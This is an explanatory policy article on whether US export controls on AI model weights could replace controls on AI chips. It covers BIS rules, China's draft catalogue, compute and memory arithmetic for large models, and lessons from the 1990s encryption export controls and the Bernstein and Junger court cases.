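# Export controls on AI model weights: can they replace controls on computing power?

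## Model weights, computing power and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the specialised chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to hold back China. A finished AI model can also be exported, because it is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with enough chips can run. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule extending export controls to the weights of the most advanced models. It never enforced that rule and repealed it in November 2026, a month after China's government proposed its own controls on weights.

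Controlling the export of model weights looks more direct than controlling chips, since governments worry about the models themselves. Whether weight controls could replace chip controls depends on how models are made, what export law can cover, and what governments want chip controls to achieve.

### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model is an artificial neural network, which turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies, and they start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this across trillions of fragments. The model's resulting abilities, from using French grammar to writing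 software, are stored in the weights.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to building AI models: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". It divides a model's life into development, in which training uses the most compute, and deployment, in which people use the finished model and its operator can run many copies at once.

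Engineers measure a training run by its total of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. For a model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens this gives about 10^26 FLOP, which is also one of the thresholds in the Chinese draft, according to Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, manages about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run gets 40 per cent of that out of each chip, 10^26 FLOP keeps 30,000 of them busy for a little over three months.

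Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. It needs no training data and doesn't change the weights. Producing one token takes roughly 2 × N operations, so the trillion-weight model needs two trillion FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of what the training run used. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and N then counts only those.) But producing about 50 trillion tokens would take another 10^26 FLOP.

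Inference also takes memory, because the chips must hold the weights while they run the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as 2.8 trillion parameters (here, weights). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes. That fits on a consumer hard drive, but it is 35 times the memory of a standard H100. Anyone with the file still needs several dozen H100s to run one copy at a useful speed, and far more to serve a country.

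The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, though not necessarily the training data. Users can then run the model on their own machines and train it further, within the terms of the licence. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are now important suppliers of these models, as Shivam notes. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic with Claude, keeps the weights on servers it controls. People use the model over the internet, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests and get answers. Users never receive the weights, and the developer can watch what they ask, refuse a request or cut them off.

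### How an export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US export rules for items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. A chip is clearly a commodity. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that this definition is much older than today's AI.

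A US firm that wants to ship servers full of advanced AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia first looks them up on BIS's control list. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. The first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, E for technology). BIS added closed model weights to the list in January 2025 under 4E091, which classes them as technology.

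Whether the firm needs a licence for a listed item depends on the destination and the recipient. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 US rules required a licence for advanced AI chips going to about 40 countries. They also required one for chips going anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's label for countries under a US arms embargo. Malaysia was not among the 40, so a Malaysian-owned data centre there could receive the servers without a licence, but a Chinese-owned one could not. BIS has since added Malaysia and four other countries to those countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting duties, so both shipments now need a licence.

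BIS can also require a licence based on the end use, meaning what the recipient will do with the item. Such a control applies to an exporter that has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which, under the EAR, includes having good reason to know of it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now presumes that the exporter knew if a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers. A firm that needs a licence and fits no exception applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy, such as case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. A company in Singapore may need a separate licence to resell the servers to a third country (a "reexport") or to hand them to another firm in Singapore (an "in-country transfer").

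BIS can act more quickly by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires that company alone to get a licence for specified exports. BIS used one in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

#### Exports that never leave the country

Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not apply to finished hardware, so a foreign engineer can work in a room full of restricted chips without anyone having exported them. But if weights are controlled technology, an AI company may need a licence before it gives them to its own foreign staff. This problem arose in practice in June 2026, when the order to Anthropic extended to the company's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown.

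#### Goods made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's leading AI chips, so a chip can go from maker to buyer without entering the United States. The United States claims authority over such chips through the foreign direct product rule. Broadly, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it meets two conditions. It must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a destination or recipient named in the relevant version of the rule. Chip factories everywhere depend on US design software and machinery, so the rule can apply to chips made in any country.

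BIS has repeatedly expanded these controls. In December 2024 it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule extended US jurisdiction to more items made abroad and added control-list entries for items including the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The January 2025 control-list entry for model weights came with its own foreign direct product rule, and BIS removed the two together.

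The EAR have a large exemption for published technology and software, meaning technology and software that is available to the public without restriction. This exemption matters more for weights than for chips, which cannot be published. An open-weight model has already been published, so anyone may send it anywhere.

### Chips, weights and access

A government that wants to limit who gets advanced AI can restrict three things, each of which gives a foreign company something different.

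A company that owns or rents chips can train its own models and run any model whose weights it holds. If it has weights but no chips, it cannot run the model. If it has both, it can run the model as often as its hardware allows, remove the safety training, and keep using the model after relations with the supplier break down. A company that can only query a model on the supplier's hardware receives just the model's answers, and the supplier can end that access at any time. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones after the June 2026 order, so it switched the two models off for everybody, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

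For years, US export law covered things that moved, but not services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to its customer. The chip rules of October 2023 forbade shipments to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but they did not expressly mention renting. As a result, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soared. BIS (2026) presented its November 2026 rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

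Governments disagree on whether access to a model counts as an export. In its order to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department treated it as one, which Mayer Brown calls novel and hard to reconcile with BIS's published opinions on cloud software. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that installing a restricted model abroad would count as a technology export, but serving foreign customers through an API, an app or a website would not, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

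### The measures so far

The chip controls date from 7 October 2022. BIS later described their purpose as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added licensing for chips worldwide and the control on closed weights. BIS suspended enforcement of the rule in May 2025, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes, but left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. The rule's replacement took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

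| Date | Measure | What it acts on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US chip controls on China | Chips, and the means to make them | BIS |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Chips worldwide; closed weights | Holland & Knight |
| May 2025 | BIS suspends enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Chips worldwide; closed weights | A&O Shearman |
| 12 June 2026 | US order to Anthropic | Two models, including access to them | Mayer Brown |
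| 16 October 2026 | Chinese draft catalogue | Weights and other AI technology above set thresholds | 谢 and 黄 |
| 19 November 2026 | US remote-access rule; AI Diffusion Rule repealed | Chips and rented computing power | Morrison Foerster |

The remote-access rule is already binding, but BIS is taking comments on it until mid-January 2027. China's consultation on its catalogue changes closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. In the meantime, Chinese exporters of the listed technologies must register their exports, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

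### What a substitute would have to do

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, contains BIS's fullest account of why it restricts computing power. The agency wants to prevent the use of chips for "training or running of advanced SI models" that could support military and intelligence work, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. (US government documents now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what others call AI.) The passage contains three separable aims: to stop a rival from building frontier models, to limit how much AI it can run, and to deny it particular dangerous capabilities.

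A strict control on weights alone would be a substitute for chip controls if, some years after the United States dropped the chip controls, China's developers had built no better models, were running no more AI and had no more dangerous capabilities than if those controls had stayed in place. If it met only some of these conditions, it would replace only part of the older policy.

A control on weights keeps a rival from receiving someone else's model, but not from training its own. Training requires data, algorithms and compute, and in this scenario the rival could buy the compute freely. The control would therefore help stop a rival from building frontier models only if foreign weights were its main way to do so, for instance as a starting point for further training. How much Chinese developers rely on American models is a disputed empirical question.

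The number of chips a rival has limits how many copies of a model it can run at once, because one copy of the weights file is enough for any number of running copies. A control on weights can therefore lower the quality of the models a rival runs without lowering the amount of AI it runs. It would come close to replacing chip controls in this respect only if the models still available to the rival, whether its own or ones anyone can download, were so much worse that running them in bulk brought little advantage.

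The case for weight controls is strongest when the worry is a specific capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. If a few dozen chips can run a copy of a very large model, limits on bulk chip purchases won't reliably stop a spy agency or criminal group from running one. Withholding the only model with the dangerous capability would stop them, but only until its weights leak or someone publishes an equally capable model. The government must also control online access to the model, because users may be able to use the capability without having the weights.

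## What follows from the physical differences between weights and chips

Chips are physical goods, whereas weights are information. Sastry and colleagues build on this difference to argue that governments should govern AI through computing power, and they name four properties that make this practical. Computing power is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs big, power-hungry data centres. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating the hardest steps.

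They then rate other parts of AI development on the same properties. Compute scores high on all four. A trained model scores low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on supply chain concentration. These ratings are judgements, so the reasons behind them matter more than the labels.

### Weights against the four properties

A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. The 30,000 chips that could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three months would therefore draw 38 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A site of that size needs permits and a large grid connection, and it is usually visible in satellite images. Its owner might still hide it underground or inside another industrial building, and an inspector who finds a data centre doesn't necessarily learn which models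 run in it. A weights file is much harder to detect. Copying it takes only a network connection and some storage, and one copy runs on so few chips that the researchers think it would be "extremely difficult" to find the computers involved.

Excluding people from chips is fairly easy. A chip that is busy with one company's work can't do another's, and whoever holds it can unplug it or cut off a remote user. A hacker who breaks into a data centre loses the use of its chips once the owner notices, but a hacker who reaches the weights can take a complete copy and keep it after being thrown out. A developer can therefore guard a closed model quite well until the weights first get out, but can hardly exclude anyone afterwards, which probably explains the medium rating.

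Chips are easier to measure than models, although companies can exploit any measure. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each number it handles. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) calculate a TPP of about 5,285 (330.3 × 16) for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. That put the card over the limit in the October 2023 rules. Nvidia then made a slightly weaker version, the 4090D, for sale in China.

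A regulator can also count a model's weights or the FLOP used to train it, but neither number measures what the model can do. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency on the order of 400 per cent a year, so developers need less and less compute to reach a given ability. He adds that many legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models because much of those models' extra ability came from a later stage of training that the thresholds did not account for. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so a control on weights, unlike one on chips, needs a rule for when an updated file counts as a new item.

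Weights appear to do best on supply chain concentration. Sastry and colleagues count only tens of organisations working at the frontier. Ball, a policy researcher, considers this an advantage for regulators, who can oversee a few large firms without greatly expanding the state. The chip industry is even more concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. At that time, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

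However, concentration among suppliers helps an export control only if the rival has to buy from those suppliers. Chinese AI companies have depended on the United States and its partners for the best chips. They do not depend on them in the same way for models, because some of the few organisations that can make advanced models are Chinese. A US control on weights removes American suppliers from the Chinese market but not China's own developers.

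### Copying and running a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill a 2.8-terabyte file. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, can transfer that file in about 37 minutes.

Moonshot AI stores the weights more compactly. According to *Kimi K3*, the technical summary published with the model, the weights are in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte, per weight, for a total of 1.4 terabytes. The software developer Willison (2026) noted on the day of the release that the download is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes. About half of the difference comes from the eight-bit scaling factor that each group of 32 weights shares in MXFP4. The rest presumably comes from parts of the network that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision.

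| Storage | File size | Time to copy at 10 Gbit/s | 80 GB chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes | 35 |
| Half a byte per parameter | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes | 18 |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 20 |

H100s usually come eight to a server, so the practical minimum for the released file is three servers with 24 chips. They would draw about 31 kilowatts, as much as 25 American homes, and would have 360 gigabytes left over for the model's working memory. Newer hardware needs fewer chips. Dell lists a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which together have more than two terabytes of memory, as suitable for Kimi K3.

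If 24 H100s reach a tenth of their peak speed, which is a rough assumption, they can run Kimi K3 at around 11,500 tokens a second, or a billion a day. The model consists of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of 896 for any one token. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion weights and takes about 208 billion operations. A billion tokens a day would keep about 230 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) writing at 50 tokens a second around the clock, which is plenty for a hacking group. A country in which 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day would need a thousand times as many tokens a day, and so 24,000 chips.

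The same 24 chips are useless for training a frontier model, because even at 40 per cent of peak speed they would need about 330 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Training a model with that much computation takes 30,000 chips three months, but someone who copies the weights gets the result in well under an hour.

Chips are harder to move and copy than weights. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 30,000 chips in their servers come to nearly 500 tonnes of freight, with invoices, customs forms and a delivery address. Smugglers do move chips, but they have to move every chip they supply, whereas one stolen weights file can be copied for any number of users. Someone who steals a chip's design still needs a factory full of specialised machines to make the chip. Sastry and colleagues note that the most advanced of these, the lithography machines, took several decades and billions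 of dollars to develop.

### Four combinations of controls

A government can withhold weights, chips, both or neither. The table shows what a capable rival could do in each case, judged against three aims: stopping it from building frontier models, limiting how much AI it runs, and denying it particular dangerous capabilities. The table is based on the assumptions that a weight control covers only the exporting country's closed models, that a chip control leaves the rival with a modest stock of chips bought earlier or made at home, and that the rival can get weights if the government doesn't withhold them.

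| What the government withholds | Building frontier models | Amount of AI the rival runs | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Rival trains its own or builds on the best foreign model | As much as it can pay for | Rival has them as soon as it gets the weights |
| Weights only | Rival trains its own | As much as it can pay for, using its own or open models | Rival waits until its own or open models catch up |
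| Chips only | Rival can adapt foreign models but struggles to train a new one | Its stock of chips sets the limit | Rival has them as soon as it gets the weights |
| Both | Rival struggles to train its own and can adapt only open models | Its stock of chips sets the limit, and its models are weaker | Rival waits, probably longer, unless a model leaks or someone publishes an equal |

Chip controls alone thus leave the third aim unmet, and weight controls alone leave the second.

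The two controls also strengthen each other. A weight control delays a rival only until it has trained an equivalent model, and a shortage of chips lengthens that delay. The shortage also makes theft more attractive. Stealing a 10^26 FLOP model saves about three months of computing for a company with 30,000 H100s and almost eight years for one with 1,000. A government that restricts chips therefore has more reason to ensure that its developers guard their weights.

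The table probably overstates what a legal control on weights would add in practice. Companies such as Anthropic already keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons, so a rival couldn't get them just by asking, even if only chips were controlled. A legal control makes a difference mainly when a company would otherwise choose to share its weights, for instance by installing a model in a customer's data centre abroad. It would have more effect if it also stopped companies from publishing weights, but the US rules have always exempted published models.

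### How far the argument for chip controls holds

The usual argument for preferring chip controls is that a rival denied foreign weights can train its own models. Chip controls leave a similar gap, because a rival that can't get more chips can still run a copied model on the few it has. Both claims are true, but each has limits.

Even with enough chips, a rival that lacked the data, algorithms or skilled people to train a frontier model could not replace foreign weights. Controls on weights would work well against such a rival, as they might against a terrorist group or a small state. Chinese developers are in a different position. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in the company's own tests. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means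 training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, and of using restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The article added that the company had not publicly responded.

Neither version supports weight controls. If the officials are right, Moonshot AI came close to the frontier by using American chips and an American model's answers, without having that model's weights. Controls on chips or access might have slowed it down, but controls on weights would not have. If the officials are wrong, Moonshot AI needed even less from American developers.

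The claim about copied models is a serious objection to using chip controls to deny a rival a specific capability. A spy agency looking for flaws in foreign software could do a lot with 230 agents running around the clock. The claim is a much weaker objection to using chip controls to limit the total amount of AI a rival runs, because 230 agents are a tiny workforce for a large economy. The rival also needs a file to copy, and if nobody publishes the best model, it has to steal that model and steal again when a better one appears.

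### When better answers take more computing power

Sastry and colleagues reported that companies already used much of their AI computing for inference. Google estimated that inference took 60 per cent of the energy its machine-learning work consumed between 2019 and 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its workload. Those estimates predate reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Kimi K3 always does this, and users can set its effort to low, high or maximum. Moonshot AI ran its published tests at maximum effort.

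Another way to turn inference into ability is to let a model try many times and keep an attempt that works. This suits tasks where success is easy to check, such as breaking into a test copy of a computer system. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts and each attempt takes a million tokens. A 99 per cent chance of success then requires 459 attempts, which the 24 chips can finish in about 11 hours. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the same chance of success requires about 46,000 attempts. These would take the 24 chips a month and a half, but 24,000 chips about an hour.

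The more a model's ability depends on inference, the less useful a copy of its weights is to someone with few chips. Chip controls then limit how well a rival's AI performs on hard problems as well as how many people can use it. They also slow the development of new models, because developers now train reasoning models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes. Most of the computing in that process is inference.

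Other changes help the rival. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips with very fast links between them, but separate copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings. Inspectors looking for one enormous site may miss many small ones. Inference also depends heavily on memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Gupta and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with US rules, has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the usual 80 for an H100. Holding the released Kimi K3 file takes 17 H20s or 20 H100s.

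Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Much of that presumably comes from better software and smaller models, which chip controls don't restrict, so a modest stock of chips can do more each year. As the cost falls, chip controls become less effective at preventing someone from gaining a fixed ability, such as designing a particular kind of weapon. They stay relevant if the danger lies in having the strongest AI, since the leading systems keep using more compute.

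### Compute first, both together, or neither

Sastry and colleagues want governments to start with compute, partly for reasons beyond the four properties. They argue that rules about how people use finished models come too late, because nobody can find every copy and a single use may do enormous harm. Someone could use a model to design a dangerous virus with little computing power, then share the design widely. They therefore favour oversight before a model exists, when its developer still needs thousands of chips. They don't claim that this is enough, and they list limits that include small specialised models with dangerous abilities, more efficient algorithms and smuggling.

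Ball accepts that compute is easier to govern than software, and wrote in 2025 that the US chip controls had worked reasonably well. But he says even leading supporters tend to agree that the controls will not stop China from developing frontier models, and defend them as a way to deny China the economy-wide benefits of AI. If a frontier model is a kind of weapon, denying those benefits does little to reduce the danger. He also thinks the controls push China to build its own chip industry and will inevitably stop working as a result.

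These are good reasons to expect less of chip controls, but they don't support replacing them with weight controls, because a China with its own chips and models would escape both. Sastry and colleagues note that others date China's drive for chip independence to long before October 2022, so the controls may have accelerated it without causing it. Even a control that works for only ten years may be worth having if those years matter.

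Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also wants the controls in hardware, though he isn't arguing for withholding chips. He is concerned about countries that can't train their own models. He cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing), and that only 30 of those offer AI chips. For the rest, open-weight models are one of the few ways to get AI they can run themselves. He argues that if governments block access to these models, users will turn to unofficial tools and less regulated suppliers, where nobody can watch for misuse. He would rather let weights circulate and build checks into chips. Each chip would provide cryptographic proof of what it is running, called attestation, and would limit the computing power available to work without that proof.

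His evidence for this displacement comes largely from chip smuggling and from office workers who use forbidden chatbots. Neither shows what happens when a government restricts weights. Attestation also doesn't cover the millions of chips already in use, and a rival that makes its own chips can leave it out. Ball worries that on-chip monitoring amounts to a security hole that the government has ordered manufacturers to install.

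Another approach is to use both controls for different purposes. Chip controls would limit what rival states can build and run. Tighter security around the most dangerous weights would keep them from terrorists and criminals, who could never train such a model but might manage to run one. Weight controls could then be less strict than if they had to replace chip controls. Developers would have to keep out gangs and disloyal employees, but not a superpower's intelligence service, which they might be unable to stop without shutting out much of their foreign talent. However, one capable developer anywhere can undo the security of all the others by publishing an equally dangerous model, so this approach eventually needs an agreement among the countries that have such developers, including China.

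Gupta and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, doubt that either kind of control works well. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Tencent in November 2024. Tencent says in its documentation that it trained the model on H20 chips, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. The researchers found settings in the training code that fit data-centre chips of that type, but they could not identify the exact chip from the code alone. Tencent made up for the slower hardware with familiar techniques, such as dividing the network into experts, using less precise numbers and splitting the model across many chips. The researchers add that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips before new rules took effect, buying them on the black market or through subsidiaries, and using them remotely through cloud companies.

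They don't think the United States should control AI software instead. A model that spots illegal fishing boats can also spot warships, so a control on the military use would hinder the civilian one. They also expect a legal challenge, because a US appeals court treated computer code as protected speech in a dispute over encryption exports in the 1990s. Instead of broad controls, they propose that the government identify the most harmful uses of AI, write benchmarks for them, and train its own models on restricted hardware to see how far a rival could get.

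Hunyuan-Large is weaker evidence against chip controls than the paper's subtitle, "The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls", suggests. The researchers call it state of the art by comparison with other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, but that comparison doesn't show how far it was behind the best closed models. Efficient software also works on fast chips, so a country with more of those chips can use the same techniques and stay ahead. Tencent could buy H20s because BIS had set its limit above them. That is a reason to lower the limit, though the researchers are right that doing so reduces American companies' sales and does nothing about smuggling.

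If the dual-use objection were decisive, it would rule out most of the EAR, including the controls on AI chips. Under any of these policies, benchmarks and monitoring would help a government track its rivals' progress but would not slow that progress.

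## The encryption export controls of the 1990s as a test case

The United States has already tried to control the export of something that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Until 2000 it tightly restricted exports of strong encryption, the mathematics that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Those controls worked better than Woodward and Rogoyski suggest, and the resulting court cases decided less than people often assume. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, because knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software, and they think open-weight models pose the same problem.

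### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were military, so the State Department classed it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that an exporter therefore needed a separate licence for each product and customer, which could take months to get. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same product elsewhere. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on what to restrict.

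In the 1970s academics developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA wanted legal power over this research but never got it. An NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The talk went ahead after the researchers consulted university lawyers.

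The government had more success with commercial products. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and building a second, more secure version for customers at home was expensive, so weak encryption became normal in the United States too. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years.

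Around the same time, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with much longer keys. After it appeared on the internet, a federal grand jury investigated him for over a year before dropping the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, so a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

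The Commerce Department took over the regulation of most encryption exports in 1996. Two years later the government relaxed the rules for keys of up to 56 bits, and in January 2000 it largely stopped using key length as a criterion. Companies could then export mass-market products after a single review, and programmers could post open-source code if they notified the government. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

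Diffie and Landau attribute the change to several pressures. Online commerce needed encryption, foreign competitors were ready to supply it, and Congress was close to loosening the rules itself. The US armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security built in. In Europe, revelations about an American-led interception network turned governments against US policy. Even so, Diffie and Landau judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years, keeping strong encryption out of most products without ever stopping research on it.

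### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish its source code, its English instructions or his academic paper on the method, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. He sued under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that source code was expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. In the majority's view, this was true even though a computer could also run the code once another program had translated it.

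The majority then found that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission. US courts accept such rules only with strict safeguards, including a short deadline for the decision and prompt review by a judge. Under the encryption rules, officials could refuse any licence they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and the applicant could not challenge the result in court.

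The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They said that much software is not expressive, and they took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. They also noted that the government may be able to block a publication that would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, but the government had not made that argument. The dissenting judge replied that most people who receive encryption code want to use it, not discuss it, so exporting it is conduct rather than speech.

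The court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. In April 2000 the court dismissed the case without deciding it again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook but said that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained restricted code. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges said that what the code does still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way".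 The judges accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but sent the case back without deciding whether it did, because the rules had just changed.

The government can win even when a court treats code as speech. In 2001, a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

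### Why the EAR leave published information alone

The EAR exempts published information partly for a constitutional reason. The US government has always claimed the power to control exports of information, but Diffie and Landau consider that claim hard to reconcile with the First Amendment and say the courts have never thoroughly tested it. Exempting published material lets the government avoid such a test. The exemption is also practical, since requiring a licence to send someone a file achieves nothing if that person can download it.

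Both reasons apply to open-weight models, which the January 2025 rule did not control. But the exemption does not permanently limit BIS. In the 1990s, the EAR exempted other publicly available software but not encryption software, and treated posting encryption code online as an export unless the poster took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. BIS could try to exclude weights from the exemption in the same way.

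The experience with encryption suggests that such an exception would be hard to enforce. Diffie and Landau report that few people who posted open-source encryption complied with the licence requirement, and that its legal basis was doubtful. They thought that even the milder duty to notify the government, which replaced the requirement in 2000, might be unconstitutional.

### What a ban on publishing weights would face in court

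If BIS required a licence to publish weights, a court would first have to decide whether weights are expression. If they are, a rule like the one in Bernstein would be vulnerable, but one with precise criteria, a short deadline and review by a judge might survive. The government would still have to show, under the test in Junger, that the requirement reduced a real harm. That would be difficult if anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model. The government would have a much better case for restricting a model that was far more capable than every open rival and had a proven ability to break into computer systems.

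Controls on closed weights face less legal risk. Diffie and Landau describe a widely accepted convention that information with a small enough circulation does not get First Amendment protection. Officials treat an aircraft's maintenance manual, for example, more like a part of the aircraft than a book. They treated companies' secret source code the same way, and would probably extend this to weights that a developer installs for one foreign customer. A ban on publication therefore carries the most legal risk, and it would also change the most in practice.

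### Whether a file of learned numbers is expression

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights are instructions for a machine. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from a list of weights without running the model or analysing it with a computer. He borrows an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr: giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not turn the padlock into speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

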